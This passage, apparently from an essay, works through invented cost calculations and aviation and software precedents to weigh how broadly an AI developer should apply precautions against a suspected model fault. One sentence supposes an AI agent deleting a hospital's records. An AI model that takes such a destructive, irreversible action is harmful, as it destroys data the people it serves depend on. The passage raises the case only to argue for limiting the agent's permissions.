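Suppose the developer needs ten days to investigate and the law firm thinks there is a 30% chance it is affected. All figures are again invented. If affected, the firm should expect 12 failures, each costing an average of $2,000 in corrections and lost business. Paying a clerk to check every citation in long files would cost $3,000 and prevent 90% of the harm. The expected saving is 0.3 × 12 × $2,000 × 0.9, or $6,480, so the firm should pay the clerk.

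The 30% is only a guess, so it helps to calculate the probability at which the decision would change. The clerk is worth paying if the chance of being affected is above 14% ($3,000 divided by $21,600), so the firm does not have to know whether the chance is 20% or 40%.

The firm could also run a test first. Suppose a test costs $500 and gives the right answer immediately.

| Choice | Cost of testing and checking | Expected remaining harm | Total |
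|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | $0 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Pay the clerk for ten days | $3,000 | $720 | $3,720 |
| Test, and pay the clerk only if affected | $1,400 | $720 | $2,120 |

A real test takes time and can miss a rare fault, so the firm might pay the clerk until it has the result.

The parcel company would decide differently. Suppose the fault would cause 50 failures in ten days if it also occurred in short conversations, and each failure would cost $5 in staff time. Even if the company were certain to be affected, it would lose $250, which does not justify a $3,000 precaution.

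Expected losses are a poor guide when a single failure could be disastrous. An agent that might delete a hospital's records should lose its permission to delete files even if the calculation comes out slightly against the restriction, because years without a failure would not make up for losing the records. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it pays for the precaution but operators suffer the failures. Intel had the same conflict when it screened Pentium owners.

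The simplest policy is to treat every deployment as affected until someone shows otherwise. It works quickly and doesn't depend on guesses about how people use a system. Such guesses went badly wrong at Dhahran. The policy also protects operators who change their habits during the investigation. When the precaution is cheap, there is little reason to screen anyone. Switching off a 787 took about an hour of labour and cost $85, or $2,380 for all 28 aircraft registered in the United States.

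A broad precaution can also be expensive. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that airlines rushed to modify about 6,000 aircraft over one weekend. Precautions can themselves do harm. Installing each new version of the Patriot's software took a battery out of action for at least one to two hours. An AI operator that switches to another model may exchange a known failure for an unknown one. CISA promotes VEX partly because it spares users from finding and fixing vulnerabilities that cannot hurt them. Operators that receive many irrelevant warnings may also stop reading them.

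The better default therefore depends mainly on how burdensome the precaution is and how severe the harm could be. If the precaution is easy to adopt and reverse, or the possible harm is severe, the developer should recommend the precaution to all operators immediately and narrow the notice as evidence arrives. If the failure is minor and the workaround is burdensome, the developer should publish the suspected trigger, mark it as under investigation, and let operators weigh the risk against the burden themselves.

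The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced a rule for all 787s with one that covered only listed 787-8s and 787-9s. It required their owners to install corrected software within a year and to keep switching off the power every 120 days until they did. The FAA first estimated that the new rule would affect 47 American aircraft, but Boeing checked its records and found 55.
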